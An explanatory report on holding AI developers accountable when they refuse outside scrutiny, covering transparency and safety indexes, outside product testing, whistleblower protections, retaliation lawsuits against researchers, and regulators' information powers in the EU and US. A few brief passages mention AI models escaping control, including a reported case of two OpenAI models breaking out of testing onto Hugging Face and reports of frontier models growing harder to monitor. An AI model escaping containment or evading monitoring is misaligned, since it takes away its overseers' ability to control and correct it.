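# Holding an AI developer accountable when it refuses all engagement with outside scrutiny

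## What a developer's refusal takes away, and what it leaves

AI developers are companies that train AI models and offer them to the public or to other businesses. Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models. Much of what outsiders know about these models comes from the companies, which publish test results, answer reporters, let researchers probe models before release and fill in questionnaires for ratings projects. Laws in the European Union and a few American states now require some of this. The rest is voluntary, so a developer that ignores a reporter's email or a researcher's request usually breaks no rule.

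Some developers habitually refuse to engage with outside scrutiny, which is examination by people they do not employ or control, such as journalists, researchers and campaign groups. They do not answer these people, give them access or take part in voluntary reviews. Regulators and courts can still act against such a company. So can the intermediaries it relies on to reach users, take payment or run its systems, such as app stores, card networks and cloud hosts. Insurers, investors and large customers can also put pressure on it. None of these groups needs the developer's goodwill, but they differ greatly in what they can force it to do and in how willing they are to try.

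### Accountability without an answer

Accountability here means a relationship in which a firm must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The definition is adapted from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about European public institutions. Bovens called the party that explains itself the "actor" and the party that questions and judges it the "forum". A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a single journalist.

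The relationship runs in stages. Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous medical advice. First the developer tells the researcher which tests it ran, which filters it installed and why it released the product anyway. Then the researcher questions that account and judges it, and consequences may follow. If the developer refuses to engage, the first two stages don't happen, so outsiders don't learn what the company knew and can't ask follow-up questions. The researcher can still reach a judgement, but with less evidence. Consequences also remain possible, because Bovens did not require the forum, here the researcher, to impose them. Ombudsmen and audit offices expose waste that they have no power to stop, and parliaments, which do have power, act on their findings.

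Bovens listed seven elements that a relationship needs before it counts as accountability, including the actor's obligation to explain its conduct and the explanation itself. On a strict reading, a developer that explains nothing is not being held to account, however severely it is penalised. Fines, orders and financial incentives can steer conduct without anybody having to justify anything, and Bovens used the broader term "control" to cover them. An app store that removes a chatbot, for example, may end the bad advice without anyone learning how it came about. In a 2010 paper, Bovens located accountability in the arrangement by which a forum can call an actor to account, rather than in how well the actor behaves. On that view, a silent company can still be part of such an arrangement if someone has the power to make it answer. Courts have that power, as do regulators that can issue formal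 demands for information. Most intermediaries can only make silence more damaging for the company.

### Forms of refusal

The plainest form of refusal is not replying. In April 2025 a group of academics invited 23 developers to take part in a review of their openness. Stability AI, which makes image generators, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI never answered, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). But one failure to reply is little evidence of a settled practice. Zhipu, now Z.ai, filled in a different questionnaire a year later, and six developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, did not immediately respond when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) covered a safety scorecard in December 2025.

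xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, was bought by SpaceX in February 2026 and was operating as SpaceXSI by late 2026. It sent the same newspaper a stock reply, "Legacy media lies", which was apparently automated. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* recounts that Reuters received the same reply when it asked about Grok's sexualised images of children. The reply gives reporters something to print but doesn't explain anything, and Bovens expressly excluded propaganda from account-giving.

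Closed doors for researchers are harder to see from outside, since companies make private arrangements. Wan and colleagues therefore looked for published terms. Midjourney, another maker of image generators, disclosed no scheme for giving researchers free credits or special access. It also scored zero on all seven indicators for monitoring after release, which cover such things as a route for reporting flaws and a stated policy on legal action against good-faith testers. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI scored zero on the same seven. (Some companies go further and sue the people who study them.)

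A firm can stop taking part in a voluntary review it once joined. Mistral, the French developer, prepared a report for the 2024 transparency index and scored 55 out of 100. In 2025 it prepared none, and its score fell to 18.

The last form of refusal is to deny that the questioner has standing. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot what personal data they collected. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. A developer with no office, staff or assets in a country can take that position with few immediate consequences.

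### How two indexes treat a firm that does not answer

Two ratings projects name the developers that do not participate. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academics at Stanford and other universities, asks 100 questions about what a developer discloses and gives a point for each adequate disclosure. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of disclosure about training, still used the December 2025 edition as its working reference in October 2026. For that edition, only 7 of the 23 companies the academics contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 14 the year before.

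The academics chose six of the other companies as too important to leave out and wrote the reports themselves, using websites, technical papers and regulatory filings. Two people scored each indicator independently, an AI agent searched for anything they had missed, and each company had a week to respond to the result. Anthropic and DeepSeek responded. xAI did not prepare a report, but it had some contact with the researchers, since Wan and colleagues thank two people there for their engagement. The remaining ten companies got no score. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. The only consequence for them was one line in a paper, whereas xAI received a published score of 14 out of 100.

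The second project is a report card on safety practices from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies, mostly on public evidence. The institute also emailed each company a 35-question survey, and five answered. xAI failed to submit for the first time since the first edition, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral sent nothing. The institute still grades companies that don't respond. Completing the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so not responding counts directly against a company and also deprives it of a chance to supply evidence.

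| Developer | Points out of 100, Wan and colleagues, December 2025 | Submitted its own report | Grade (score out of 4.3), Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | No | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
| OpenAI | 35 | Yes | C (2.28) | Yes |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 41 | Yes | C (2.01) | Yes |
| Meta | 31 | Yes | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| Z.ai | Not scored | No | D- (0.88) | Yes |
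| Alibaba | 26 | No | D- (0.87) | No |
| xAI | 14 | No | F (0.65) | No |
| DeepSeek | 32 | No | F (0.47) | No |
| Mistral | 18 | No | F (0.33) | No |
| Midjourney | 14 | No | Not graded | Not surveyed |

Some of the gap in the table is an artefact, so the table does not prove that silent firms are worse. In the transparency index, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the others 25, partly because a company can reveal facts in its report that no outsider could have found. Wan and colleagues checked this by looking at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log or downloadable model weights. On these, reporting companies averaged 4.6 and the rest 3.5. The gap is smaller but remains, which suggests that firms that don't write reports do tend to disclose less in general.

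The same problem is worse in the safety index. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh in the edition whose survey it skipped, and the institute reported "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. xAI may have no such team, or it may have one it hasn't disclosed. Yet Z.ai, which answered the survey, and Alibaba, which did not, finished a hundredth of a point apart. Companies that answer the survey also don't necessarily behave well. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) led with the weakened commitments of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all of which had filled in the survey.

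Bad marks have a weak record so far of getting companies to engage. Cumming (2025), announcing the institute's previous safety index, welcomed survey answers from five of eight companies as a win for transparency. Seven months later, the number was still five, out of nine companies. In between, xAI received a near-record low score on the transparency index. It engaged less afterwards, though nothing shows that the score was the cause.

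### The developers' reasons

Developers have reasons for keeping quiet, and some of them are good.

Developers most often cite trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. Google told the index team that exact figures for training compute, combined with details of a model's design, could show competitors how it works and help attackers reverse-engineer it. Anthropic marked 27 of the 100 indicators as proprietary. IBM published its figures and scored 95, but the model it described cost about $10 million to build, and a company that has spent far more has more to lose by helping its rivals. Security is also a valid concern, though sometimes overstated, since eight of the thirteen companies, including Google and Anthropic, were able to outline how they protect their models from theft.

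Developers also have legal reasons to stay silent. Copyright owners are suing several of them over training data, which gives those companies a strong incentive not to discuss their sources. Published test results about a model's dangers could help a future plaintiff. To the company, silence is ordinary prudence, and an outsider has no argument likely to outweigh it.

A developer's distrust of its questioners can be hard to dismiss, even when it is badly expressed. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Elon Musk, who controls xAI, posted a Grok answer that called one technology news outlet "garbage", like most legacy media. That is abuse and not an argument, but a developer might reasonably doubt that a campaigning organisation will grade it neutrally. One indicator in the safety index records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing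 superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A developer can therefore score lower because it honestly disagrees with the statement.

A small firm can fairly cite a lack of staff, but for a large firm this is the weakest excuse. One company told the index team that its people were too busy. Reporting on 100 indicators within four weeks, or six with an extension, takes real work, though the startups Writer and AI21 Labs did it and came second and third.

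All of these justify withholding particular facts, but not a blanket refusal to reply. A company that declines and explains why gives the forum something to judge, whereas an automated insult does not. Google's paragraph about trade secrets is, in Bovens's terms, a small piece of account-giving.

### Going round the obstacle

Critics who get nowhere with a developer can take their case to someone the developer cannot ignore. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink describe campaigners using this move against governments, and call it the boomerang pattern. Campaigners whose own state ignores them pass their evidence to allies abroad, who press their own governments or an international body to put pressure on that state. In one case from the book, in 1978 the United States held back export credits that Argentina's military junta wanted,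 and the junta then agreed to let the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights inspect the country.

Keck and Sikkink also argue that the target has to be vulnerable, either because outsiders control something it needs or because it cares about the gap between its promises and its conduct. A developer that answers the press with an insult has shown that it cares little about that gap, at least where reporters are concerned, so outsiders have to rely on controlling something it needs.

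This pattern has already worked once in AI, though slowly and only in shaping general rules. The 2023 transparency index found most developers opaque, and Wan and colleagues report that its findings fed into the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act. The EU had powers of compulsion that the academics lacked. Whether passing on evidence in this way works against one defiant company depends on who receives it, and five questions help to sort the possible recipients.

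1. Does the developer depend on the channel? Dependence is how much a developer would lose if a supplier, market or backer withdrew, and how quickly it could find a replacement. The size of the loss comes first. A ban in a country where a company has few customers costs it little.

2. Can the developer replace it? AI21 Labs and Writer disclose that they rent computing power from outside providers. xAI and DeepSeek disclose clusters of their own, so a cloud company has less to withhold from them. A large loss that lasts a week may change nothing.

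3. Will the holder of the channel act? An app store or an investor may have ample power and also a share in the developer's revenue. A regulator may have the power and no staff. This is a question about motives, and the law on paper does not answer it.

4. Can critics show the harm without the developer's help? Anyone with an account can record what a chatbot writes. Training data is another matter: on 59% of the transparency index's indicators about data, computing power and other inputs, only companies that wrote their own reports scored a point. Where the proof lies inside the company, a channel that needs proof before it moves will stall unless somebody can compel disclosure.

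5. Can anyone verify a change? The Future of Life Institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, because it cannot check them. Changes also lapse. OpenAI named its computing provider for the 2024 transparency index and withheld the name in 2025. A developer under pressure can promise a fix, wait for attention to move on and quietly undo it, unless someone keeps testing the product or has a right to look inside.

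## Building a case without the developer's help

Anyone who wants a regulator, an app store or a court to act against a silent developer has to bring evidence. It comes from using the product as a customer would, from documents the company had to file for other reasons, and from people who work there.

### Testing the public product

A tester can send a chatbot a list of prompts and record the answers without the developer's permission or any access to the model's inner workings. Each recorded answer shows what the product did on a certain date for a certain kind of user. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to a self-described 14-year-old even once, the record shows that this can happen.

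A test that finds no harmful answers proves much less than one that finds some. If 300 independent prompts draw no harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, because the upper limit after n clean trials is roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. For a product that handles a million conversations a day, 1% means 10,000 harmful answers a day. So confirming that a developer has fixed a fault can take far more testing than finding it did.

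The developer can also object that the tester wrote strange prompts that no customer would use. Researchers avoid this objection by sampling what the product does for real users, as they did when they counted Grok's sexualised images on X. A sample of public posts shows how often the behaviour occurs in those posts, but it misses private chats. Collecting thousands of posts usually requires scraping (automated downloading), which many companies' terms forbid.

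Neither method shows what happens inside the company. If a model recites pages of a novel, it very probably trained on the text, but failure to recite them doesn't rule that out. Prompts don't reveal whether managers knew of a danger before release. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model, and they may not even hear of an accident involving one. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of testing and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, which a developer that shuns scrutiny might not have published.

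### What naming companies achieved

The best-known evidence that outside tests change products predates chatbots. *Gender Shades*, published by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in 2018, tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of parliamentarians, balanced by gender and skin type, and accessed the software as any paying customer would. In December 2017 they sent the results to IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii in a draft that didn't name the companies. The version published about seven weeks later named all three.

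*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first study | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
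| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

IBM released a new version 66 days after it received the results, and the other two took about six months. Accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women, though the software still misjudged them more often than any other group. IBM announced an error rate of 3.46% for these women, counting only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. The outside retest found a rate of 16.97%, and without it IBM's fix would have looked much better than it was.

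The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is suggestive but weak. Nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have been improving too. Companies were also not randomly assigned to the two groups. Raji and Buolamwini picked Amazon because police forces were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study.

The result is also weak evidence of how a developer that doesn't mind bad publicity would respond. The three named companies sold to businesses that could compare error rates, and each could see that its rivals were on the same list. The fix also made their products more accurate overall, so they lost no customers by making it. Megvii seemed the least responsive of the three (at least in English-language sources) but cut its overall error the most. A company can ignore its critics and quietly use their findings, but it needs a commercial reason to do so. A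 developer that advertises its chatbot as less restricted than others may have a commercial reason to leave the fault unfixed.

Later experience is less encouraging, since participation in the Foundation Model Transparency Index has fallen even though it names developers. The face-analysis study did continue to have an effect, mostly because other people used it. Shareholders cited it in a letter asking Amazon to stop selling the technology to police. In June 2020, after mass protests over racial justice in the United States, IBM left the market, Amazon paused police use for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress passed a law. The study gave campaigners numbers to use, but the protests probably had more influence on when the companies acted.

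### Filings and public records

Companies have to file documents with stock-market regulators, courts and permitting offices whether or not they talk to reporters, and false statements in many of these filings carry penalties. Filings are good evidence of who owns a company, whom it owes, who is suing it and what it has built. They rarely describe how a model behaves, and a private company files much less than a listed one.

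A developer's own lawsuits can be informative, because a company asking for an injunction has to give a judge its reasons. xAI, whose stock reply to journalists gives none, asked a federal court to block a California law that makes developers disclose what went into training their models. The court refused, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* describes the state's defence of that ruling on appeal. The suit doesn't reveal the training data, which xAI is suing to keep private.

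Public-records laws, such as the US Freedom of Information Act, let anyone request documents that a government agency holds. These can include contracts, inspection reports and the company's letters to officials. The laws don't cover files that only the company has, and agencies can withhold trade secrets. Requests therefore work best against a developer that sells to the government or has needed a permit from it.

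### Insiders

To show what a company knew, outsiders need either an employee willing to talk or discovery in a lawsuit. An employee can supply internal test results, emails and dates, and can reveal the existence of a model nobody outside has seen. But one person's view is partial, and an anonymous report is hard to check without supporting documents.

In the EU, insiders can go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Its *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports with documents attached, and a secure inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. Anyone with a professional connection to the provider can use it, including contractors, shareholders and board members as well as employees, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The tool opened in November 2025,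 but legal protection against retaliation began only on 2 August 2026, the date given in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). European employment protection may also do little for an engineer in California or Hangzhou.

Researchers and campaign groups have more limited options for complaining. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* is open to the public, but it requires a name and contact details and doesn't accept complaints under Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of companies that make general-purpose models. Only businesses that build their own products on such a model have a form for those complaints. A campaign group with evidence that a frontier developer has broken these rules can still write to the AI Office, but it would do better to find a business customer willing to sign a complaint.

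California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Who has protection depends on what they report:

- Any employee may report a breach of the law, including SB 53 itself. That covers a developer that fails to report a serious incident on time, or a large developer that makes materially false statements about its safety practices.
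- Only a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may report a danger that breaks no law. The danger must come from what the Act calls a catastrophic risk. Public.law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the threshold as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

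A chatbot that harms teenagers one at a time falls well outside the second category. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that contractors have no protection under either category, although developers often hire them to test models for dangers. It also calls the definition of "covered employee" unclear, so a worried engineer may not know whether they qualify.

The Act helps employees who sue over retaliation. Under the text FindLaw publishes, an employee only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. The state fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, too little to matter to a frontier developer, so the deterrent is the employee's own lawsuit. The Act protects reports to California's attorney general, a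 federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or outside researchers. An insider who wants to take evidence outside the company and keep the Act's protection must therefore go to an official, and the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the attorney general has a clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law.

### Retaliation against researchers

Outsiders can test an AI system without the developer's permission, but they can be sued for it. The clearest examples involve X, the social network that Elon Musk bought in 2022 and merged into xAI in March 2025.

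In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had scraped posts to study hate speech and disinformation. X argued that the scraping broke its terms of service and that the group had run a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. Charles Breyer, a federal judge in California, dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). X appealed. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges were sceptical at the hearing and that one doubted the defendants could be liable for publishing true information.

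The second suit, which X filed in a Texas federal court of its choosing in November 2023, went differently. It targeted Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog that had reported big brands' advertisements appearing next to neo-Nazi posts. Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the case in August 2024, reasoning that Media Matters had targeted advertisers based in Texas (Fortune, 2024). *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists* (Brewer, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the court ordered the watchdog to hand over those lists and information about its editorial process in discovery. X is also suing in Ireland. A California judge had blocked that case, but an appeals court lifted the block in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to object (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*).

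Media Matters has run up about $15 million in legal costs and has considered layoffs, bankruptcy and closure. The figure comes from a New York Times report relayed by the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, and includes the cost of legal disputes with several Republican state attorneys general. The Federal Trade Commission also investigated Media Matters, even though a regulator can be the critics' best hope against a defiant company. A judge halted the investigation in August 2025 after finding "retaliatory animus" behind it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC’s Politically Motivated Attack* (2025).

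A lawsuit can harm researchers even if they win. Activists sued a group of election researchers, including Renée DiResta, for supposedly running a censorship programme. The case took three years to fail, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 2026. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026) argues that the suit silenced the researchers anyway. No company brought that suit, but a developer with a large legal budget could expect much the same effect if it sued.

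In its complaint against Media Matters, X alleges that the group manipulated its feed to produce pairings that ordinary users would hardly ever see. Whether or not that is true, testers should publish the number of attempts as well as the hits, because that makes them harder to accuse of manipulation.

To reduce the legal risk, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed safe harbours in 2024. Developers would promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise matters because a developer can end the research at once by banning an account, without going to court. But these commitments are voluntary, and the developers most likely to sue are unlikely to make them. Binding a hostile developer would take a statute that overrides its terms of service. Legislators would then have to decide who counts as a researcher,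 since companies have fair reasons to stop rivals and data brokers from scraping their users' posts.

### What goes in the file

A complaint to a regulator needs to describe a breach of a law the regulator enforces, in a place where it has authority. On the AI Office's complaint form, complainants give the country where the incident happened and a detailed description of the alleged infringement. A complaint to an app store depends less on law and more on demonstrating the problem. It needs to include the store rule in question, the current version of the app, and steps that let a reviewer reproduce the problem in a few minutes.

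Courts require more than any other venue. *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026) recounts how activists' case against election researchers failed for lack of standing, jurisdiction and evidence. A plaintiff must have suffered a harm that the defendant caused, and must sue in a court with power over the case. A researcher who has only found a fault usually can't sue over it, so the case needs an injured person who is willing to.

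The core of all of them is the same record of prompts, complete answers, dates, model version, account settings and number of attempts. Developers change their models without notice, so a fault that nobody recorded properly may be impossible to reproduce a week later. Writing to the developer before publication is also worthwhile, even if a reply is unlikely, because proof of delivery makes it hard for the company to claim later that it didn't know. The letter can list the internal tests and messages that would settle the matter, so that a regulator with the power to demand documents knows which to ask for first.

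## Regulators' power to demand answers

A regulator can ask a developer the same questions a researcher would, and can penalize it for not answering. Lawyers call a formal demand for documents or answers a request for information. A developer that replies has to explain its conduct to officials who can judge it, although the explanation usually is not made public. The European Union has the fullest set of these powers over AI developers. American officials rely on new state laws and much older general powers.

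### The EU's four steps

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and are often built into other companies' products. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the powers cover any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

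The Commission usually starts by requesting information. It can ask for the technical documentation that developers must already keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn about fines. A developer's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they send. The AI Office may hold talks with the company first, but it doesn't have to, so a developer can't block a request by declining to talk.

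If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also go straight to an evaluation when investigating a systemic risk, which is a large-scale danger from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access through an API (the interface that lets software send prompts to a model) and access to source code. It also allows the Commission to bring in independent experts.

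Under the detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can go much further and demand the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. It can ask for every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did. Outside researchers can't get any of this from an unwilling company.

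The third step, under Article 93, is corrective measures. The Commission can require a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Gao singled out withdrawal as the most striking new power. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. If the developer breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the evidence points at first sight to a breach.

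The last step is a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

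The maximum fine is the same whether a developer breaks the Act's main rules, ignores a request, gives a false answer, refuses access to its model or disobeys a corrective measure. A developer that expects an evaluation to go very badly might therefore conclude that refusing access is no more expensive than granting it. In that case, the threat of withdrawal is the better deterrent, because the developer pays a fine only once but earns nothing in the EU from a model while it is withdrawn.

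The EU's AI Office has additional powers over developers' own chatbots. Amendments published in July 2026 put it in sole charge of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms. Grok appears to qualify on both counts, because xAI makes both the model and the chatbot, and the EU has designated X as such a platform. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the AI Office can carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties for these systems. A draft regulation from October would give the Commission five years to fine a company. Any of six investigative steps would restart the five years, up to a limit of ten, which would make it harder for a company to wait out an inquiry.

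### Silence and false answers

EU competition officials have long requested information from companies in two ways. A company may ignore a "simple request" without penalty, but it risks a fine if it gives a false answer. If the Commission issues a binding decision, the company must answer, and the Commission can penalize it for not answering as well as for answering falsely.

The AI Act blurs this distinction. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, so on paper a developer can be fined for ignoring even the first letter. But the warning required in each letter covers only incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and officials seem to be following the older practice. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first letters were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv's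 *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a developer doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the developer then risks a fine for silence.

In practice, a company can probably ignore the first letter safely, but a careless answer puts it at risk immediately. Ignoring the second letter carries the same risk as answering it carelessly. Access to a model works differently because, under the implementing rules, the Commission demands it by decision from the start.

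### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to make them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, describes the office's approach until then as very cooperative.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv about two sets of letters. One went to an undisclosed number of companies with the "most advanced" models and asked how they:

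- protect their models against theft, whether by people or by an AI;
- give outside evaluators access;
- deal with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- monitor how people use a model after its release.

The second set went to more than 30 companies and covered how they comply with EU copyright rules. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but many had published very little or nothing.

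Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission chose the companies in the second group because they had either not published the summary or not answered informal questions about copyright. A company could therefore receive a formal request just for staying out of voluntary talks, although some may have received one only because their summary was missing. The safety letters followed a similar logic. Virkkunen said they didn't go to every developer because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. A developer that ignores an informal question from the AI Office is now more likely to receive a formal one.

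The Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI or DeepSeek received a letter or replied to one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

The publicly reported follow-up concerns two companies whose problems were already known. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to a report in the news outlet Rapporteur, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Officials wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. They also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies answer voluntary surveys, so their cases are weak evidence of how the AI Office would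 handle a developer that answers nobody.

### A quick concession in Ireland

The clearest recent case of a defiant company giving way to a regulator comes from data-protection law. In November 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked X to stop training AI models on information gathered by Grok Bot, an AI agent X offers its users. Some of that information concerned other people, who may never have known the agent existed. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to a Politico report relayed on 17 November by EconoTimes in *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*.

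This request was probably effective because X had good reason by 2026 to take the regulator seriously. X has its European headquarters in Dublin, and the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The regulator had also shown that it would go to court when, in August 2024, it asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from training Grok on European users' posts. Within days X agreed to suspend the training, and it made the commitment permanent the following month.

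X also gave up little by conceding. It lost one source of training data but could keep offering the product, and its competitors were giving up something similar. On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* that several companies, which it did not name, had planned to train models on private messages and had now committed not to. It attributed the commitments to "extensive engagement" over recent weeks, which is much less time than a formal investigation takes.

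X is less compliant when a rule affects more of its business. It challenged the Irish media regulator's online safety code in court and won permission to appeal. *Irish regulator probes X over age checks* (Dina, 2026) reports that the regulator then opened an investigation into X's age checks and parental controls in September 2026, which could lead to a fine of 10% of turnover. So the Grok Bot case shows that X will comply quickly with a narrow request from a regulator it has reason to fear, but not that it has become cooperative.

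It is also too early to know how long the change will last. A suspension is easier to reverse than a binding commitment, and it does not affect models already trained on the data. Outsiders can't see what goes into X's training runs, but the regulator has promised to make sure that companies keep their commitments, and it has legal powers to check.

### American demands

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the closest American equivalents to the EU's rules, but they rely mainly on what developers publish and report.

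SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Developers have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties.

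The RAISE Act, which New York's governor signed in December 2025, has a similar design. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York has not yet been able to enforce it. Illinois has since passed a law of the same type, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

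California is not much further along. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state was still beginning to implement SB 53 and had not yet settled basic questions such as which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports.

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless a judge or Congress overrides it, but the threat of a federal lawsuit may make a state more cautious about bringing a test case. Some members of Congress want a federal regulator instead. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets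 30 AI Companies*, reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, the penalty for one violation would exceed SB 53's limit on the fifth day.

Older powers are broader and don't depend on the size of the model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can order a company to file a special report even if nobody suspects it of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including xAI, OpenAI and Meta, asking how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. State attorneys general can issue similar demands under state consumer laws. Texas used this power in August 2025 to investigate Meta and Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots. Congressional committees can subpoena documents and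 witnesses about almost any subject they might legislate on.

| Power | Who enforces it | Penalty for silence | Penalty for a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, apparently only after a second request | Same maximum, from the first request |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation |
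| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York's attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Same |
| FTC order for a special report | FTC, through the courts | About $700 a day, after 30 days' notice | Fine or prison if wilful |
| State consumer-protection demand | State attorney general, through the courts | Usually none until a judge orders compliance | Varies by state |
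| Congressional subpoena | Justice Department, if Congress refers the case | Up to a year in prison | Up to five years in prison |

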